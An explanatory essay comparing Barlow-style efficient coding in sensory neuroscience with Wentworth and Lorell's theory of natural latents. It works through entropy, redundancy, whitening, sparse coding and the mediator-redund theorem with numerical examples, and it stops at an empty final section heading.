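# Redundancy in Perception and in Concepts: Efficient Coding and Natural Abstraction Compared

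## What is redundancy, and why do two theories seem to disagree about it?

Efficient coding is a theory in neuroscience about how the senses represent the world. The psychologist Fred Attneave and the physiologist Horace Barlow began it in the 1950s. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that sensory relays, the points in a nerve pathway where one set of cells passes signals to the next, recode their messages to cut redundancy while losing comparatively little information. Natural abstraction is a theory about why different minds in the same world end up with much the same concepts. John Wentworth and others, who have developed it since about 2020, propose that a good concept picks out information that many separate parts of the world each carry. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the example of a bicycle's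 colour, which a viewer can work out from almost any small patch of a picture of the bike. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's programme, calls this idea the Redundant Information Hypothesis.

In the theory of efficient coding, perception removes redundancy, and in the theory of natural abstraction, concepts consist of redundant information. Perception therefore seems to discard the information that makes up concepts. Whether it does depends on what redundancy means in each theory. Both theories draw on information theory, the mathematics of signals that the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948.

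### Measuring what signals share

The basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

When the logarithms are base 2, the unit of entropy is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of exactly one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because its tosses are more predictable. Atick (1992) stresses in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* that an improbable message counts as informative whatever it means.

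Mutual information measures what two variables have in common. It is the drop in an observer's uncertainty about one variable on learning the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair treated as a single variable.

Take two neighbouring pixels in an image where every pixel is either black or white. Each is black half the time, and the two agree 90% of the time. So both are black with probability 0.45, both are white with probability 0.45, and each of the two mixed pairs has probability 0.05. Someone who counted the pixels separately would credit them with one bit each, or 2 bits in all. The entropy of the pair is smaller:

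H(X,Y) = −2 × 0.45 log₂ 0.45 − 2 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 1.47 bits.

The difference, about 0.53 bits, is the mutual information. An observer who has seen the first pixel has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the second instead of a full bit. Pixels that agree nine times in ten share only about half a bit because unrelated pixels of this kind would already agree half the time. The mutual information rises to 0.92 bits at 99% agreement and reaches 1 bit at perfect agreement.

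There are several ways to extend mutual information to more than two variables. The one that matters most here is total correlation, which Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011), in *Multivariate information measures*, credit to Watanabe:

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ).

Total correlation is zero exactly when the variables are independent. For two variables it equals the mutual information, so for the two pixels it is again 0.53 bits. Its weakness is that it doesn't show how the dependence is distributed among the variables, as Williams and Beer (2010) point out in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*.

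Three black-and-white pixels, each black half the time, are enough to show the problem. Suppose the second always matches the first, and the third is independent of both. The total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Now suppose the first two are independent, and the third is black exactly when they differ. The total correlation is again 1 bit, but no pixel alone gives any information about any other, and the dependence appears only when all three are examined together. If a concept is information that an observer could get from each of several parts separately, total correlation does not distinguish the first case, where the first two pixels share such information, from the second, where no pixels do.

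Shannon's redundancy measures how much of a channel's capacity its signals leave unused. The capacity C is the most information the channel could carry, and the signals carry a smaller amount, H. *Redundancy reduction revisited* (Barlow, 2001) expresses redundancy as the difference, C − H. Atick, like Barlow in 1961, divides this difference by the capacity to get a fraction, R = 1 − H/C. The two pixels could carry 2 bits but carry only 1.47, so their redundancy is 0.53 bits, or about 27% of capacity.

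That gap has two possible causes, and Atick separates them by adding and subtracting the sum of the individual entropies:

C − H = [C − ΣH(Xᵢ)] + [ΣH(Xᵢ) − H].

The left bracket is the capacity wasted because some symbols are more common than others. The right bracket is the total correlation. Written English has both kinds of redundancy. With 27 symbols (the letters and a space), each symbol could carry about 4.76 bits. The unequal frequencies of the letters reduce this to 4.03 bits, and the dependence of letters on their neighbours reduces it further to about 1.4. Unequal frequencies waste about 15% of the capacity and dependence about 55%, so English is roughly 70% redundant. In the two-pixel image, only the right bracket contributes, because black and white are equally common.

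Photographs of natural scenes are redundant on a similar scale. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, describe an experiment in which Daniel Kersten asked people to fill in missing pixels in pictures with 16 grey levels. From the share of correct guesses, Kersten estimated that each pixel carried about 1.4 bits of information, out of a possible 4. Graham and Field (2009), in *Natural Images*, report that eight-by-eight-pixel patches of natural scenes with 256 grey levels have about 40% of the 512 bits of entropy that pure noise would have. They also cite an estimate that correlations between pairs of pixels account for only about 40% of the redundancy in such patches.

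### Redundancy in the world and redundancy in the code

In 1961, Barlow used "code" to mean the complete list of input messages and the output message each one produces. If each input produces a different output, an observer could recover the input from the output, so the code loses no information. Barlow explained that such a code can still change redundancy, because redundancy depends on the channel's capacity as well as the information in it, and the output channel may have less capacity than the input channel.

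Redundancy can occur in the input or in the code that represents it. *Input redundancy* is statistical dependence among parts of the world or of the sensory input, such as neighbouring patches of an image. Simoncelli and Olshausen call natural images redundant in this sense, since people see only a very small fraction of all possible images. *Code redundancy* is dependence or duplication among the elements of a representation, such as neurons. Simoncelli and Olshausen also explain that an efficient group of neurons should avoid code redundancy, so no two neurons should encode the same information and their responses should be statistically independent. A code with independent elements is called a factorial code because the probability of any joint response is the product of the separate probabilities.

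The two pixels show how much input redundancy and code redundancy can differ. Each of the three codes below represents the pixels without losing information, and the figures follow from the definitions above.

| What the code sends | Capacity | Sum of separate entropies | Joint entropy | Total correlation of the outputs | Shannon redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels as they are | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 27% |
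| The first pixel, and whether the second differs from it | 2 bits | 1.47 bits | 1.47 bits | 0 | 27% |
| Each pixel twice, on separate lines | 4 bits | 4 bits | 1.47 bits | 2.53 bits | 63% |

The input redundancy is 0.53 bits in every row, because the code doesn't change the image. Code redundancy ranges from zero to almost five times the input redundancy. The middle code is factorial, meaning its two outputs are independent. Its "differs" signal is on 10% of the time whatever the colour of the first pixel.

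Yet the middle code has the same Shannon redundancy as the first. This illustrates a general point in Atick's review, that a factorial code that keeps all the information does not by itself reduce total redundancy but turns dependence between symbols into unequal use of symbols. In the example, the spare capacity is now in the "differs" line, which is silent nine times in ten. Barlow (2001) calls this visible kind of redundancy *manifest* and the dependence in joint probabilities *hidden*. Saving capacity takes a further step, sending the unequal signals through a smaller channel. When a neuroscientist writes that some part of the brain reduces redundancy, the evidence may therefore be about independence between cells or about the size of the channel.

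Whether a signal counts as input or code also depends on the stage of processing. Atick's mathematics applies to any two consecutive layers of the visual pathway, so the signals leaving the retina are the code of one stage and the input of the next. For the comparison with natural abstraction, the relevant input is the world itself or the raw sensory data.

### Latents and codes

Wentworth and Lorell write about latents rather than codes. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observed variables but that nobody observes directly. One of their examples is a die of unknown bias, where the rolls are observable and the bias is latent. The rolls are dependent for someone who does not know the bias, since a run of sixes makes another six more likely, but independent for someone who does.

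For the two pixels, a latent could be the shade of the surface behind them. If the surface is dark or light with equal probability, and each pixel shows the true shade about 94.7% of the time with independent errors, then each pixel is black half the time and the two agree 90% of the time, as in the example. Once an observer knows the shade, neither pixel gives any further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with this property a *mediator*. They call a latent a *redund* if an observer could work it out from any one of the observed variables alone. The shade is fairly close to being a redund, but a single pixel still leaves about 0.30 bits of uncertainty about it. A *natural latent* meets both conditions, exactly or approximately, and in the theory it is the formal counterpart of a good concept.

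A code has units and a capacity, and in an animal it requires cells and nerve impulses. A latent has none of these requirements or properties, because it is part of a model of the world. A brain might represent the shade of the surface with one neuron or thousands, but this would not affect how well the shade satisfies the conditions for a natural latent, which depend only on the latent and the observed variables. Simoncelli and Olshausen's efficiency conditions apply to the statistics of neural responses and do not specify which features of the world those responses represent.

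Studies of real neurons use further measures, many of which bring in another variable, usually the stimulus, and compare the information several neurons jointly provide about it with the information each provides alone. Information that each neuron provides separately is called "redundant", and the extra information available only from reading them together is called "synergistic". Timme and colleagues compared a range of these measures on small model systems and on recordings from cultured neurons. They concluded that researchers have never settled exactly what the two words should mean, that the measures give different results, and that no single measure can be considered the correct one. The names are also inconsistent, since total correlation is also called "multi-information" and "integration". A redundancy value for a group of neurons means little without its formula, so each of these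 measures needs to be defined where it comes up.

### What the answer could be

One possibility is that the theories conflict, so that a system that does well by one standard must do badly by the other. For example, making the units of a code independent might break up the variables that many parts of the input share, or keeping those variables intact might force the units to duplicate one another. In that case, measurements on brains and artificial networks should show a trade-off in which more efficient codes preserve fewer concepts.

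The theories might also complement each other. Barlow (2001) argued that an animal must identify what is redundant in its sensory messages, because the redundancy can reveal structure in its surroundings that matters for survival. If a brain arrives at an efficient code by finding shared structure, then coding efficiently would also tend to produce good concepts, and a system that improved at one task should usually improve at the other.

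Or the two theories might concern different things. Efficient coding would then be about the resources needed to carry signals through nerve tissue, and natural abstraction about which variables in the world are worth having a concept for. Evidence that neurons duplicate one another's signals would count against efficient coding but not against natural abstraction. Nor could we work out how many neurons should carry a variable from a proof that it is a natural latent.

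## Why did Attneave and Barlow think perception removes redundancy?

Attneave's *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (1954) starts from the fact that the light receptors in an eye do not vary independently. Someone who knows whether a few receptors are firing can guess better than chance whether the others are firing and whether the same few will fire a moment later. Attneave regarded this as another way of saying that the world is lawful.

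Attneave measured how predictable an image is with a guessing game that Shannon had used on printed English. He took a picture of a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk, against a white wall, and divided it into 50 rows of 80 cells. Players started at the bottom left and guessed the colour of each cell in turn, continuing until they were right. Blind guessing would produce about 4,000 errors. The six players made between 13 and 26. Attneave estimated that the picture contained between 34 and 156 bits of information. Since 4,000 independent cells of three colours could contain 6,340 bits, the picture was between 97.5% and 99.5% redundant.

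Players who had reached the brown of the desk kept guessing brown correctly. They made mistakes where the colour changed, but once they had learned where a straight edge ran, they made mistakes only where it turned a corner. They made few mistakes on the right side of the bottle, because it mirrors the left. Attneave concluded that the information in an image lies mostly along contours, especially where they bend sharply. He drew a sleeping cat by marking 38 sharp bends in its outline and joining them with straight lines, and the result still looks like a cat. *Information along contours and object boundaries* derives the claim about bends mathematically and adds that, on a closed outline, inward bends carry more information than outward ones.

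Attneave inferred that a major function of perception is to describe the stimulation more economically than the receptors do. He asked how an engineer would transmit pictures compactly, and listed ten methods. For a patch of uniform colour, the engineer need only send the colour and the boundary. If a pattern recurs, the engineer can describe it once and list where it appears. All of these methods keep what the parts of the image have in common. For example, the brown of the desk fills about 1,200 cells of the ink-bottle picture, and the economical description includes it once. This shared colour is the same sort of information as the colour of Wentworth and Lorell's bicycle.

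Some of Attneave's methods lose information, though. One of his examples is a field of 19,600 small cells, each randomly black or white. The field has no redundancy and contains far more information than a viewer can take in, yet it looks uniform. Attneave suggested that viewers average out the details of such a pattern and perceive only its texture, which depends on the size of the cells and the share of them that are black. An engineer could send those two numbers and let the receiver fill in the cells from any table of random numbers. The viewer loses the detail specific to each cell but keeps the statistics that any large patch would reveal. The 1954 paper therefore already contains something close to the idea behind natural abstraction, as well as the idea behind efficient coding.

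### Barlow's economy of impulses

Barlow came to the same idea from physiology. A 1959 conference paper of his included a simple "optimal code finder" for two nerve fibres, which he described with P. E. K. Donaldson. In the 1961 chapter, he compared sensory relays to a bird's wing, whose anatomy makes little sense to someone who does not know that birds fly. He offered three hypotheses about what the relays are for. The first, the "password" hypothesis, was that they detect particular stimuli that matter to the animal, such as the small moving objects that make a frog snap. The second was that they are filters that other parts of the nervous system adjust. Barlow gave most of the chapter to the third, that relays reduce redundancy by passing on only new information.

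Barlow thought these hypotheses could all be true, but they differ in how much of the incoming information a relay keeps. A relay that detects passwords discards most of it, while one that reduces redundancy can keep all of it by using a reversible code. Barlow compared this to a morning newspaper that doesn't report that the sun set last night. Readers don't conclude that it failed to set, because they know newspapers leave out such events. Similarly, a relay can save impulses on expected signals without misleading the rest of the nervous system. Barlow accepted that a real relay might lose some information, but he did not consider the loss essential to the code.

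Later definitions of efficient coding are looser, and Simoncelli and Olshausen say explicitly that it does not require an invertible transformation. In Barlow's original version, however, removing redundancy does not mean discarding whatever appears often in the world.

To say which reversible code is best, Barlow needed a measure of cost. He assumed noiseless fibres that either carry an impulse or don't in each short interval of time. If there are F fibres, with R intervals per second and an average of I impulses per second in each fibre, the capacity is

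C = −FR [(I/R) log₂(I/R) + (1 − I/R) log₂(1 − I/R)].

A fibre's capacity is greatest when it fires in half of its intervals, just as a fair coin has more entropy than a biased one. Because fibres normally fire less often than that, a code that carries the same information with fewer impulses uses a smaller channel. A factorial code does not achieve this reduction by itself. Barlow's rule was therefore to give the most common inputs the outputs with the fewest impulses, and to keep the outputs with more impulses for rare inputs.

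Two input fibres, A and B, can carry four possible messages in any interval. These can be paired one-to-one with the four messages of two output fibres, X and Y, in 24 ways, each of which is a reversible code. Barlow considered a case where both inputs fire rarely and B hardly ever fires without A. The frequencies below are invented for illustration, and the code follows his rule.

| Input | Intervals out of 100 | Input impulses | Output | Output impulses |
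|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fires | 85 | 0 | Neither fires | 0 |
| A alone | 8 | 8 | X alone | 8 |
| A and B | 6 | 12 | Y alone | 6 |
| B alone | 1 | 1 | X and Y | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 21 | | 16 |

The recoding saves about a quarter of the impulses and, by Barlow's formula, reduces redundancy from about 17% to less than 1%. Output X fires exactly when A and B differ, like the "differs" signal in the two-pixel example. Barlow drew attention to this because it means that a single fibre in an efficient code can stand for a relation between inputs.

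Choosing a code this way requires a record of which messages are common, so the code becomes a rough model of the environment. Barlow compared using such a code to looking at a scene through the negative of a long exposure, which turns whatever has stayed the same a uniform grey and makes changes stand out. He thought the code would make learning easier, because an animal looking for the cause of a reward could ignore signals that occur much more or much less often than the reward does.

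He also named a task that efficient coding would hinder. Controlling the pupil seems to require the average amount of light entering the eye, and the code tends to subtract such averages. A great many receptors share this information, so in this case efficient coding makes shared information harder to use, although a reversible code does not destroy it.

Barlow thought his hypothesis applied to concepts too. He traced the idea back to Ernst Mach and Karl Pearson, who argued in the late nineteenth century that concepts and laws of nature bring order to experience for the sake of "economy of thought". This seemed to Barlow to be the same idea as recoding to reduce redundancy.

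Barlow predicted from the hypothesis that common stimuli should evoke fewer impulses, that the code should change when the statistics of the stimuli change, and that single cells may respond to complex features. He also speculated that very few active cells, perhaps only one at a time, might represent a whole scene. The brain would then have to distribute the result to all the parts that need it, which adds redundancy again. The mathematical work that followed used the 1961 version of the goal, which Barlow revised forty years later.

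### Two receptors

Barlow's rule is impractical for a real sense organ because the number of possible codes grows extremely fast with the number of fibres. Later theorists made the problem manageable by considering only linear codes, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. They also considered only the correlations between pairs of inputs. The solution to this simpler problem is whitening, which removes these correlations and gives every output the same variance.

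Two neighbouring receptors are enough to show how it works. Let c₁ and c₂ be their signals, measured as departures from the average light level. Suppose that they are jointly Gaussian (they follow the two-variable form of the bell curve), that each has a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. The information they share is

I(c₁;c₂) = −½ log₂(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 1.2 bits.

Now replace them with a scaled sum and a scaled difference:

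s = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and d = (c₁ − c₂)/√2.

The variance of s is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the variance of d is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. s and d are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated signals that are jointly Gaussian are independent, so the transformation removes the 1.2 bits of dependence between c₁ and c₂. It is reversible, since c₁ = (s + d)/√2 and c₂ = (s − d)/√2. Atick uses this example without specifying the correlation.

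Dividing each signal by its standard deviation, about 1.38 for the sum and 0.32 for the difference, completes the whitening. This amplifies the difference √19 (about 4.4) times as much as the sum. Without this step, if the output cells had equal ranges, the cell carrying the difference would use very little of its range.

The sum is mostly what the receptors have in common. Either receptor alone accounts for 95% of the variance of the sum but only 5% of the variance of the difference. Whitening therefore reduces what the receptors share relative to how they differ, while keeping the shared part as a separate output.

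There are other ways to whiten the same pair, because any rotation of two independent Gaussian signals with equal variance produces two more. One rotation keeps each output close to its own receptor:

o₁ ≈ 1.94c₁ − 1.22c₂ and o₂ ≈ 1.94c₂ − 1.22c₁.

These outputs are also independent, with a variance of 1. Each receives excitation from its own receptor and inhibition from the neighbour.

### From images to the retina

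The same method extends to whole images. Any image is a sum of gratings, which are patterns of smoothly alternating light and dark stripes. A grating's spatial frequency, f, is the number of stripe cycles per degree of the visual field. If the statistics of images are the same at every location, gratings of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so they can replace the sum and difference used for two receptors. In natural scenes, the gratings' variance, called their power, falls roughly as 1/f². Their amplitude therefore falls roughly as 1/f, so doubling the frequency about halves the amplitude.

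Atick derives the best linear code by choosing the gain K(f), the amplification at each frequency, that minimises

E = ∫ K(f)² S(f) df − λ ∫ log K(f)² df,

where S(f) is the power of the input. The first term is the total power of the output, which for Gaussian signals can stand in for the sum of the separate entropies. The second penalises the loss of information, with λ setting the size of the penalty. Without it, the cheapest code would be silence. Differentiating with respect to K(f)² at each frequency gives

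S(f) − λ/K(f)² = 0, so K(f) = √(λ/S(f)).

Since S(f) is proportional to 1/f², a whitening filter's gain must be proportional to f for its output to have equal power at every frequency. The filter therefore amplifies fine detail more than coarse detail.

The retina does something similar. Its output cells, the ganglion cells, send their fibres through the optic nerve to the brain. Each has a receptive field, the small region of the retina where light affects its firing. In many ganglion cells, light at the centre of this region excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, while in others the reverse happens. Under broad, even light the excitation and inhibition largely cancel, so these cells respond relatively strongly to finer detail, as o₁ and o₂ do in the two-receptor example.

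Atick compared the prediction with two sets of sensitivity measurements made in bright light. Multiplying the measured gain by the 1/f amplitude of natural scenes gave a nearly flat output at low frequencies, as whitening requires. At higher frequencies, the gain stopped rising and then fell. In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, Atick and Redlich (1992) attribute this limit to noise, which a pure whitening filter would amplify along with fine detail. Recordings support only part of the prediction. *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace* (2016) reports that the power spectrum of ganglion cells falls less steeply than that of natural scenes but is not flat.

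The first quantitative evidence came from flies. In 1982 Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs measured the correlations in natural scenes and calculated how much inhibition from neighbouring receptors would cancel them. As Simoncelli and Olshausen recount, the predicted inhibition matched surprisingly well with measurements from cells just behind the receptors of the fly's compound eye.

Atick also applied the sum and difference to colour. Red and green cones, the receptors for longer and middle wavelengths, have overlapping sensitivities, so their signals are correlated. Their sum signals brightness and their difference signals colour. The peak sensitivities of these cones are about 30 nanometres apart in one species of macaque and about 90 in goldfish, so they overlap more in the macaque. Atick uses this to explain why the two retinas organise colour differently.

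These successes depend on assumptions beyond efficiency. Many linear codes whiten equally well, including ones whose receptive fields look nothing like those of ganglion cells. Atick derives the centre-surround shape by also assuming that neighbouring cells all have the same receptive field and that each takes input from a small area. Both assumptions are reasonable for a retina.

### Sparse coding

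Whitening removes only pairwise correlations. Simoncelli and Olshausen use two pictures to show how much structure remains. One is random Gaussian noise with the amplitude spectrum of a natural scene, and it contains no edges or contours. The other is a whitened photograph, in which the edges are still clearly visible. Its pixels are uncorrelated but far from independent, because an edge is a relation among many pixels.

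In 1987 David Field noticed that filters tuned to stripes of one orientation usually give responses close to zero on natural images, and occasionally very large ones. Both kinds of response are much more common than they would be in a Gaussian signal. Field called such responses sparse. The filters that gave the fewest significant responses had proportions in the range found in simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges and bars at particular angles.

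Bruno Olshausen and Field dropped the assumption about the shape of the filters in 1996. They modelled each patch of an image as a weighted sum of basic patterns,

I(x, y) ≈ Σ aᵢφᵢ(x, y),

where φᵢ is a pattern and aᵢ is the amount of it in the patch. Starting from random patterns, they adjusted the set on hundreds of thousands of patches from natural scenes. Their aim was to make as many of the aᵢ as possible equal to zero while keeping the error of the reconstruction within a limit. The patterns that emerged were small and striped, each with its own position, angle and fineness, and they strongly resembled the receptive fields of simple cells. Nobody had built edges or orientations into the model.

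Sparseness reduces dependence because a unit that is nearly always silent has low entropy. Total correlation is the sum of the units' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. If the code keeps all the information, the joint entropy is fixed, so making the units sparser lowers the total correlation. Olshausen and Field's method keeps the information only approximately, but in 1997 they recast it as a search for components that are both sparse and independent. Other researchers obtained similar patterns with related methods. The result also fits Barlow's economy of impulses, since only a few units need to be active for each image.

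The units never become completely independent. The model adds patterns together, but in a real scene near objects hide the ones behind them. Simoncelli and Olshausen show that two units can be uncorrelated and still dependent, because the responses of one vary more widely when the other responds strongly. No further linear step can remove this kind of dependence, but in 1999 Simoncelli and Odelia Schwartz found that dividing each response by a weighted sum of its neighbours' responses could. At least some of the dependence comes from long contours, which pass through the receptive fields of many units. Once a code has accounted for short stretches of edge, the redundancy left among its units partly reflects the larger shapes those edges belong to.

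## Why does natural-abstraction theory make redundancy the mark of a concept?

Natural-abstraction theory is about information that many parts of the world share, like the brown of the desk in Attneave's picture. Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* begins with the concept of a pencil. Someone could learn that pencils usually consist of wood around a graphite core by examining any of a great many pencils, and could then predict what is inside the others. On a smaller scale, an observer could work out the speed of a spinning gear from any small patch of the metal, and could then predict how every other patch is moving. Wentworth proposes that a good abstraction is information that people can learn in many places and apply in many places.

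Most information is not redundant in this way. An observer who knows the exact motion of one atom in the gear learns almost nothing about a distant patch. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner use a mouse running from a cat to explain why. The movements of the cat's hairs have effects, but noise swamps them before they make any difference the mouse could predict. The cat's position and direction have more lasting effects, so they are worth tracking. Physical influences pass from each place to its neighbours, and most details are lost along the way. Information that does travel far has to be present at every stage, which makes it redundant.

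The speed at which children learn words is another reason to look for concepts in shared information. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples. A one-megabyte image contains eight million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 8,000,000 possible images. A learner who considered every possible way of sorting them into dogs and non-dogs would need a label for nearly all of them. Babies must therefore have narrowed down what a word could mean before they hear it. They also see different dogs from the ones their parents grew up with, so the likely meanings must be patterns that can be learned from either set of dogs.

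### Correlated attributes in psychology

Psychologists had a similar idea in the 1970s. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) pointed out that attributes do not occur independently, since an animal with feathers is more likely to have wings than an animal with fur. They therefore rejected the view that the world is a continuum which each culture divides up arbitrarily. It helps an organism to predict as many properties as possible from any one property, which favours many narrow categories, but also to ignore differences that don't matter, which favours fewer and broader ones. They thought that "basic" categories such as *chair* are the broadest ones that still follow the correlations in the world.

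To test this, they asked 200 students to list the attributes of objects at three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. The students listed very few attributes for the broadest categories and significantly more for the middle ones, but the number did not increase significantly again for the narrowest. The prediction failed for living things, where the large increase came at *tree* instead of *oak*. The researchers attributed this to the students' limited knowledge of trees.

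In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch summarised the theory as saying that people get the most information for the least cognitive effort when their categories follow the structure of the world they perceive. This combines the "economy of thought" that Barlow had taken from Mach and Pearson with redundancy in the input. But Rosch insisted that this structure belongs to the perceived world, so a dog, with its much finer sense of smell, encounters correlations that people never notice. Rosch was explaining the categories of human cultures and did not try to prove that two different minds would share any. Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics addresses the conditions under which two minds must share categories.

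### Mediators and redunds

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be observed parts of the world and Λ a latent. Λ is an exact mediator if the parts are independent given its value:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

When this holds only roughly, Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the true distribution and one that factorises in this way. Written out in entropies, the error is

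ε_med = ΣH(Xᵢ | Λ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ).

This is the total correlation that remains among the parts once an observer knows Λ. For two parts, it is their conditional mutual information, I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

Λ is an exact redund if each part alone determines it, so that Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for some function fᵢ of every part. The error here is the uncertainty about Λ that a single part leaves. An approximate redund satisfies

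H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε_red for every i.

A latent can meet one of these conditions without the other. The bias of a die is a mediator between rolls, but a single roll reveals little about it. The colour of a bicycle is a redund over small patches of its picture, but it may not be a mediator, because the patches could also share something else, such as the lighting.

Temperature very nearly meets both conditions, so it is an approximate natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, an observer could estimate the temperature precisely from either of two well-separated chunks, each with very many molecules. Once the observer knows the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no further information about the other.

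Exact natural latents are rare. Two observables have one only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the observables are independent given that shared value. Two copies of a letter with separate coffee stains have one, the text, as long as the stains fall at random and leave the text legible. The two pixels that agree 90% of the time have none, because all four combinations of black and white sometimes occur, so nothing that varies with the first pixel can always match something that varies with the second. The shade of the surface behind them is only an approximate natural latent. Its redundancy error is 0.30 bits, and would fall to about 0.05 if the pixels agreed 99% of the time.

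### Why a mediator determines a redund

The central theorem is that if a latent Λ is a mediator and a latent Λ′ is a redund over the same observables, then Λ determines Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell compare the mediator to a pipe that carries all the information between X₁ and X₂. An observer could learn Λ′ from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so Λ′ must have gone through the pipe, and an observer could learn it from Λ too.

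Wentworth and Lorell prove the general theorem with diagrams. For two observables, exact conditions and latents with separate possible values, a short calculation is enough:

1. Since Λ′ is a redund, Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
2. Choose any value λ that Λ can take. Given Λ = λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent as well.
3. For any value v, the probability that both functions equal v is therefore the product of their separate probabilities of equalling v, given λ.
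4. Both functions always equal Λ′, so all of these probabilities are the same number, p = P(Λ′ = v | λ). Step 3 becomes p = p².
5. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. The probabilities of the different values of Λ′ add up to 1, so one value has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0. Knowing λ therefore settles the value of Λ′.

The approximate version bounds how uncertain someone who knows the mediator can be about the redund:

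H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

To derive it, split the uncertainty on the left into a part that X₁ would remove and a part that would remain:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁,Λ).

The second term is at most H(Λ′|X₁), because extra knowledge cannot increase uncertainty on average. The first term is at most the information X₁ provides about Λ′ and X₂ together, conditional on Λ. By the chain rule, that information is I(X₁;X₂|Λ) plus whatever X₁ adds about Λ′ once X₂ is also known, and that addition is at most H(Λ′|X₂). If both redundancy errors are at most ε_red, the bound becomes ε_med + 2ε_red, as in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem.

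They work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The median of the first batch is nearly a redund, because the first batch determines it completely and the second leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. After 1,000 flips, the majority is in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of about 6%, and in those cases the second batch leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty.

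Wentworth and Lorell's bound is then 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch leaves no uncertainty, the version with separate error terms halves this to 0.058 bits. If Carol knew nothing, she would have a full bit of uncertainty about the median, so the bias very nearly determines it. The median does not determine the bias, because coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time will both produce a majority of heads. It is also a poor mediator, because anyone who has seen about 900 heads in one batch will expect about 900 in the next.

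A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so the theorem implies that every other mediator determines it and that it determines every other redund. This makes it the smallest mediator and the largest redund. In the gas, for example, the complete motion of all the molecules between two chunks is a mediator, and it determines the temperature. The temperature in turn determines whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C, which is a redund. Any two exact natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they contain the same information.

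### Translation between two models

Two agents can make identical predictions and still explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. Each agent's model has its own latent, which is a mediator. Alice wants to be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever mediator he uses.

Alice can be certain if and only if her latent is a natural latent. If it is, then it is a redund, and because Bob's latent is a mediator, the theorem implies that Bob's latent determines Alice's.

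Conversely, suppose that every mediator Bob could use would determine Alice's latent. Bob could use X₁ itself, since someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. So X₁ must determine Alice's latent, and by the same argument, so must X₂. Alice's latent is therefore a redund, and since it is also a mediator, it is a natural latent.

This argument is the theory's best reason for connecting concepts with redundancy, because it derives redundancy instead of assuming it. Wentworth and Lorell looked for latents that any model of the right kind would contain, and found that such latents had to be redundant. In the example of the two letters, if Alice's latent included a coffee stain from one copy, Bob's might not, because he could explain everything the copies have in common without knowing about the stain. If Alice left out a paragraph, her latent would no longer explain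 why both copies contain it.

The same reasoning could apply to successive scientific theories. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly using a natural latent, then a new theory that makes the same predictions and fully explains how those parts are related must contain that latent in some form.

The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same parts and agree in their predictions about those parts. Bob's latent must also account for all of the dependence between the parts, or nearly all of it in the approximate version. A person with a crude model that leaves strong correlations unexplained might not have Alice's concept. The guarantee is also only that Alice's latent can be calculated from Bob's, not necessarily the reverse. If Bob memorised the state of every molecule in one chunk of gas, he could calculate Alice's temperature, but Alice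 could not reconstruct Bob's memories from the temperature.

Some sets of observables have no natural latent. For example, three flips of a coin of unknown bias have no exact natural latent, and even the best approximation is poor. The flips are independent given the bias, but one flip is too little data to estimate the bias well.

Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal arguments that real minds will often use natural latents where they exist, which the theorem does not show. First, a system that has to predict one part of the world from another through a channel with limited bandwidth would tend to keep the smallest mediator. Second, a system whose conclusions must not depend on any single input would tend to track the largest redund. The bandwidth argument starts from the same kind of scarcity as Barlow's economy of impulses, but Wentworth and Lorell use it to choose what to represent,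 whereas Barlow used it to choose a code.

### Recognising a dog from its atoms

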